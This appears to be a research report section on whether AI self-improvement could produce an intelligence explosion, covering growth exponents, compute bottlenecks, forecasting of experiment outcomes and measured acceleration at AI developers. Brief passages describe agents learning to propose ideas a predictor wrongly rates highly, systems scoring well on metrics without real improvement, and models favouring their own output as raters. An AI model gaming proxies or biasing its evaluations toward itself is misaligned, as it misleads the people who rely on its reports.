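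Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from that 1.4. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They reduce it to 3 because their scenario has no growth in compute for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to invent new methods for, and to 1.2 because returns usually worsen over time. Each step is reasonable, but much of this is judgement, and the adjustments are large: they raise the figure almost threefold, then cut it by more than two-thirds. The final r is so close to 1 that a modest change to any step could reverse the result.

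*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks that AI already handles, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can handle. Progress on one can't make up for a lack of progress on the other. With Tadepalli's values, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. Lasting acceleration therefore requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1.

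Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with an index that combines many benchmarks, and roughly estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up while the index rose 16 points, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold and probably an overestimate. The table rescales this result to the same threshold of 1.

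| Estimate | Central value | Range | Chance of being above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden, after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | About 60% |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 49%, counting both returns |
| Tadepalli, capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 49%, counting both returns |
| Cunningham and colleagues, recent years | 0.6 | – | – |

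The first three rows draw on overlapping studies of efficiency, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about the speed of efficiency progress matters more than all the other uncertainties combined, and published estimates of that speed differ about tenfold. The last row describes a period when people did most of the research, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value is rising.

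Ord shows that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on returns along the whole path, so even an exact value of r today, measured over a short stretch of that path, is only limited evidence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, comparing the gain from each round of self-improvement with how much harder research has become, but treats it as a local condition that can change.

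Progress can also be fast below the threshold. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### When experiments need scarce compute

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the supply of chips, so compute could become a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025) model this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experimental compute. The table shows how research effort changes when thinking increases and compute stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

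| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, which here is twice the starting level. In the economists' equation, R then stops growing and φ falls to 1 − β, so growth can't keep accelerating if ideas get harder to find. When σ is above 1, the original condition on r applies.

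Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at the scale of the latest model became more expensive. Measuring compute by how many such experiments it can run gives a σ of about zero, which means that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

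Both results come from the same 27 observations, so the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. A different fraction would have little effect on the estimates if it stayed constant, but a changing fraction could bias both.

Researchers may not need many full-scale experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could catch bugs before a run, stop failing runs early and choose more promising experiments. How much better choices help depends on how well anyone can predict an experiment's result.

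### Adding unpredictability to the models

None of these models derives its exponent from how unpredictable the world is. Benthall discusses prediction but doesn't derive a growth rate from its limits, and Felten uses a curve taken from chess. Ord lists chaotic systems among the things that might limit intelligence but doesn't connect them to the growth equation. Davidson and Houlden extrapolate past trends and say that they don't model how AI systems would improve software. Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste, which includes a sense of which ideas will work, to future work.

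A simple extension can supply the missing link. Suppose a developer can afford N experiments a month and a share s of them succeed. Each success improves the software by a proportion that shrinks as A^(−β), because ideas get harder to find. Then

dA/dt = N × s × A^(1−β)

Better prediction raises s. If 5% of candidate ideas would work, a developer who chooses at random has s = 0.05. Now suppose the best possible forecaster, using everything known before the experiments, can identify a tenth of the ideas as having a 40% chance of working and the rest as having a 1.1% chance. If the developer has at least ten times as many ideas as it can test, it can test only ideas from the promising tenth, which raises s to 0.40 and makes progress eight times as fast.

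This forecaster is still often wrong. It lowers the expected Brier score only from 0.048 to 0.034, an R² of 0.29. As with the eviction forecasts, choosing well can still bring a large reward when R² is fairly low.

But that reward has a ceiling. No forecaster with this information can do better than eight times the random rate by choosing from the promising group, and even perfect foresight would give only 20 times, because s can't exceed 1. If human researchers already choose experiments that succeed 20% of the time, the best possible forecaster is only twice as good as they are. (Real successes differ in size, so finding the few big ones could be worth much more. The multiplier still has a ceiling if there is a limit to what one experiment can gain.)

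Once s reaches its ceiling, it acts as a constant multiplier, which changes how fast the system moves along its growth curve but not the curve's shape. If the rest of the equation has φ = 0.5, an eightfold multiplier raises A at time 10 from 36 to about 1,700, a level it would otherwise reach at time 80. Each doubling still takes 41% longer than the last. If the rest has φ = 1.5, the eightfold multiplier brings the singularity forward from time 2 to time 0.25. A much lower ceiling, with a multiplier of 1.2, would delay it only to 1.7.

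The multiplier matters in practice even when the regime stays the same. As Ord notes, if AI made research ten times faster, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### What sets the exponent

While s is rising, it adds to the exponent. Suppose N is fixed, 1 − β is 0.5 and s grows as A^0.6. Then φ is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If s starts at 5%, it reaches 40% after 2.9 units of time, when A has grown 32-fold. After that, s stops rising, so φ falls to 0.5 and progress slows. Someone who measured returns during the first stage would find a value above the threshold and might wrongly predict an explosion.

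Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt, and describe other causes. For example, if two processes each use half of the compute and AI cuts the compute one of them needs by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half. *Why AI may not foom* applies the same reasoning to a programmer who spends 5% of the time reading code. A tool that made reading instantaneous would save only that 5%.

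Once s reaches its ceiling, the long-run regime depends on N and β. If better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so that N grows as A^0.6, then φ stays at 1.1 and the acceleration continues. If every useful experiment has to be as large as the latest model, and developers use each efficiency gain to build a bigger model, N stays fixed and φ stays at 0.5. The second case matches Whitfill and Wu's finding that σ is near zero. Unpredictability contributes to that outcome because a ceiling on s removes one of the main ways thinking can replace experiments, but experiments that need less compute could still keep the process going.

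Unpredictability could change the regime directly if the ceiling on s fell as AI systems became more advanced. For example, researchers might find it harder to foresee how a change will affect a larger, more complicated system. Suppose experiments come to require fewer resources, as in the accelerating case, but the best achievable success rate halves each time A grows 32-fold. That subtracts 0.2 from the exponent, so φ falls from 1.1 to 0.9 and progress gradually slows. To detect this, a developer would have to record predictions before each experiment and check whether the best forecasters' success rate declined from one generation of models to the next.

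## Evidence from AI research itself

Better prediction could speed up AI research, but how much depends on how predictable the experiments are. AI researchers have large advantages here. They can often test a change in the way a model learns by training a small model in hours or days, while a drug company may wait years for the results of a trial. They also control almost everything that goes into a run, including the data and the random starting values, and can repeat it as often as their budget allows.

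Repeating training runs averages out much of the noise. Suppose a change raises a model's average test score by half a point, but luck in the random starting values gives each score a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher trains one model with the change and one without, the changed model will score higher only 64% of the time. With 16 runs of each, the changed models will have the higher average 92% of the time. Training 16 copies of the largest models would cost far too much, so developers make most of their comparisons on small ones.

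*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) lists several ways to predict the results of an expensive training run. Scaling laws predict its final loss from a set of smaller completed runs, and a ladder of small models can predict its performance on particular tasks. Researchers can also extrapolate from the first part of the run and stop it if the forecast is poor.

Stopping failing runs early can save a lot of compute. If one run in ten succeeds and researchers can recognise a failure after a fifth of the run, each success takes one full run plus a fifth of a run for each of the nine failures, or 2.8 runs' worth of compute instead of ten. Without early stopping, they would need a success rate of 36% to do as well. This assumes that the early signs are reliable, but some methods start slowly and overtake the others later.

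Forecasts of training runs work partly because they predict averages. Two runs with different random starting values end with very different parameters but usually almost the same loss, much as two winters have different storms but similar average temperatures. A particular ability can be harder to forecast because it may have little effect on the average loss.

Some questions about AI systems still take a long time to answer. To find out whether a system can run a company well, somebody has to let it run one for several years or trust a simulation. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it practised at computer speed, which real-world tasks don't allow. Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI chief executives therefore don't automatically apply to AI researchers.

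### Guessing which idea will work

Even quick experiments use a lot of resources if most of them fail. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether anyone can pick the better ideas in advance. They gave language models descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs came from conference papers. At least one idea in each pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so that data could not have contained the result.

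GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52% of the time. After Wen and colleagues trained it further on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers, it reached 77%. The same further training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%, so the gain depended on the model as well as the examples. (The test put each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Scoring 52% under that rule is slightly better than it looks.)

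Training GPT-4.1 on reasoning it had written itself lowered its accuracy slightly, to about 48%, perhaps because a model that can barely beat chance writes poor explanations. The original GPT-4.1 did better with more information, scoring 39% on 600 pairs when given the abstracts of related papers and 53% when given summaries of the full papers.

The team also recruited 25 experts on language processing for a harder set of 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have got only 27 right, so these results were hard for experts to predict.

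Published papers are a biased sample, since researchers seldom publish ideas that fail. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons, and it got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well in about 8% of such tests, so this is only modest evidence of skill on new ideas.

Several papers followed in 2026. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* applied the approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* gave five leading models the harder task of predicting the actual score that each of 288 ideas would achieve.

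*TasteVal* (2026) also tested how well models predict experiments' scores, and compared their errors with an estimate of the irreducible error. Each experiment came after at least two others with known scores, so a simple forecast was to repeat the latest score. (Repeating the best score so far was slightly more accurate.) By October 2026, models had closed half the gap between the error of the latest-score forecast and the irreducible error. The paper extrapolates that they will have closed 90% of the original gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. That would require the remaining gap to halve about every 21 months.

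AI experiments are a good place to look for such a floor, because researchers can rerun them with new random numbers and see how much the scores vary. The floor might be lower for a forecaster who could read an experiment's code as well as its description.

Anthropic tested a related skill by giving Claude records of real research sessions, cut off at a difficult point, and having it choose the next step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score against the human researcher rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the sessions stopped just before the researcher took a wrong turn. Claude's choices were compared with ones that had turned out badly, so 64% doesn't mean it has better judgement in general.

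### What a better guess saves

If each experiment has the same independent chance of success, the average number needed for one success is 1 divided by that chance. The people who tested the unpublished ideas spent an average of 103.4 hours on each.

| Share of tested ideas that work | Experiments per success | Hours of work per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1,034 |
| 20% | 5 | 517 |
| 50% | 2 | 207 |
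| 100% (perfect foresight) | 1 | 103 |

Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% cuts the experiments needed per success from ten to five, while raising it from 50% to 100% cuts them only from two to one. But for a developer who runs 100 experiments, the returns are steady, because every ten-point rise adds ten successes.

A predictor that is right in 77% of pairwise comparisons would bring only part of this saving. Suppose one idea in ten works and a researcher tests one idea from each pair. Exactly one idea works in 18% of pairs, and both work in 1%. If the predictor picks the working idea in 77% of the pairs where only one works, the success rate rises from 10% to about 15% (0.01 + 0.18 × 0.77). At 64% accuracy, it rises to 12.5%.

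Comparing more ideas would raise the success rate further. A three-round knockout among eight ideas would bring it to 31% at 77% accuracy and to 19% at 64%, if mistakes in different rounds were independent. In practice, a predictor that overrates a bad idea in one round will probably overrate it again in the next, so the gain would be smaller.

Researchers may also run an experiment to learn something, in which case the idea most likely to succeed isn't always the best one to test. An experiment with a 50% chance of success gives one bit of information on average, while one with a 90% chance gives only 0.47. *rTaste* (2026), which compares AI agents' expectations with the results of experiments they proposed, notes that an agent wastes its budget if it chooses experiments with predictable outcomes or is confident in expectations that turn out to be wrong.

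Predictions can replace some experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes a method called WMRL, which trains research agents on a language model's predictions of how their experiments would turn out. But the agents may learn to propose ideas that the model wrongly predicts will work.

### How much of the research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models of who led each piece of work. It also doesn't show how much faster the research went, because the company may have given Claude the easiest work first.

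METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 to measure how fast the company's models were improving, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

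Much of this rests on evidence that outsiders can't check. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The acceleration is also clearer in models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote on X that it was hard to say exactly how much.

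In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, putting their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they could be consistent with the slower overall pace. If AI makes 52% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.9 times faster.

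METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would be a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Unpredictable experiments had evidently not prevented a large acceleration. But most of that acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant, so it may reflect faster coding and analysis more than better choices of experiment. *rTaste* cites a METR assessment of four leading AI developers that found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

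In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

An unpredictable world doesn't explain these failures. A model that stops after one attempt gives up the main advantage of experiments that are easy to repeat, and one that misses the key finding already has the results. Better training might fix both problems. Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's use of its own models as raters.

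### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematics has no noise from the outside world, because the truth of a mathematical statement doesn't depend on measurements or on how people behave. People fail to predict whether a statement is true because the calculation needs too much computing power or because they lack a good idea. AI has also made its fastest progress in mathematics, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with a maker of mathematics videos.

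In November 2026, for example, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The first version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, ran to 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. A computer can check every step of even the longer version, which nobody could comfortably read.

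Reliable checking also helps with training. Transformer explains that an AI system can generate many mathematical problems, keep the answers that pass a check and use them as training data. AI research has partial equivalents of such checks, because a computer can detect whether a program runs and measure a trained model's loss.

The main difference between AI research and mathematics is how much computing each check takes. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If each check takes a minute, a computer needs about 17 hours to find a success. If each check requires a day of training, the same search takes almost three years, or a day with 1,000 times as much hardware. Training results are also noisy, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Progress in mathematics therefore shows what AI can do when feedback is certain and takes little computing, which is true of only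 some tasks in AI research.

Even in mathematics and science, some judgements take far longer to check than a proof does. The value of a new concept may become clear only after others have built on it, which Patel's interview with Sanderson suggests can take a century. Patel notes in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, that Copernicus's Sun-centred model at first made worse predictions than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. A system that kept only the ideas that scored best immediately would have rejected Copernicus's model.

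Similarly, neural networks lost to other methods on many tasks for years because researchers had too little data and compute to train them well. During those years, a quick experiment would have misled researchers about the future of neural networks, however many times they repeated it.

### Why Patel and Erdil expect different speeds

Patel used to be more sceptical about the pace of AI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he attributed recent progress mainly to huge amounts of data made for particular tasks. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

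Patel predicted much faster progress in an essay of November 13, 2026. Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes him as saying that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

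Patel's argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) relies on a comparison with mathematics. He says that AI research also has many results a computer can check, such as a model's loss on text it wasn't trained on, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that improve one result often help with other tasks. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, began as a method for translation.

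Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, objects that defining a good measure is most of the work, since a system can learn to score well without getting better at what people want. Loss on unseen text is easy to check, as Patel says, but it is an incomplete guide to progress because small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. METR similarly warns that its own index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

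Patel has also changed his view of what the need for data implies. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in other fields. If AI systems can do AI research, they could therefore improve the data too. But the study covered general training text, not the expert demonstrations that Patel had earlier considered essential for each new skill.

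Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

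Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI software by many powers of ten with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove many current limitations, including the need for so much data.

The measurements are consistent with both views. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Its current strength would then be 0.1 to 0.2 of what is required, compared with the 0.6 implied by the figures of Cunningham and colleagues, although the two models define the loop differently.

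Neither Patel's forecast nor Erdil's depends on the world being unpredictable. Patel relies on results that are quick to check, and Erdil doubts that software can improve that much without more compute and data. But unpredictability does affect how much research a fixed pool of compute can support. In the example with a 10% success rate, perfect foresight is equivalent to having ten times the compute. An improvement of many powers of ten would also require experiments that use less compute or ideas that bring larger gains.
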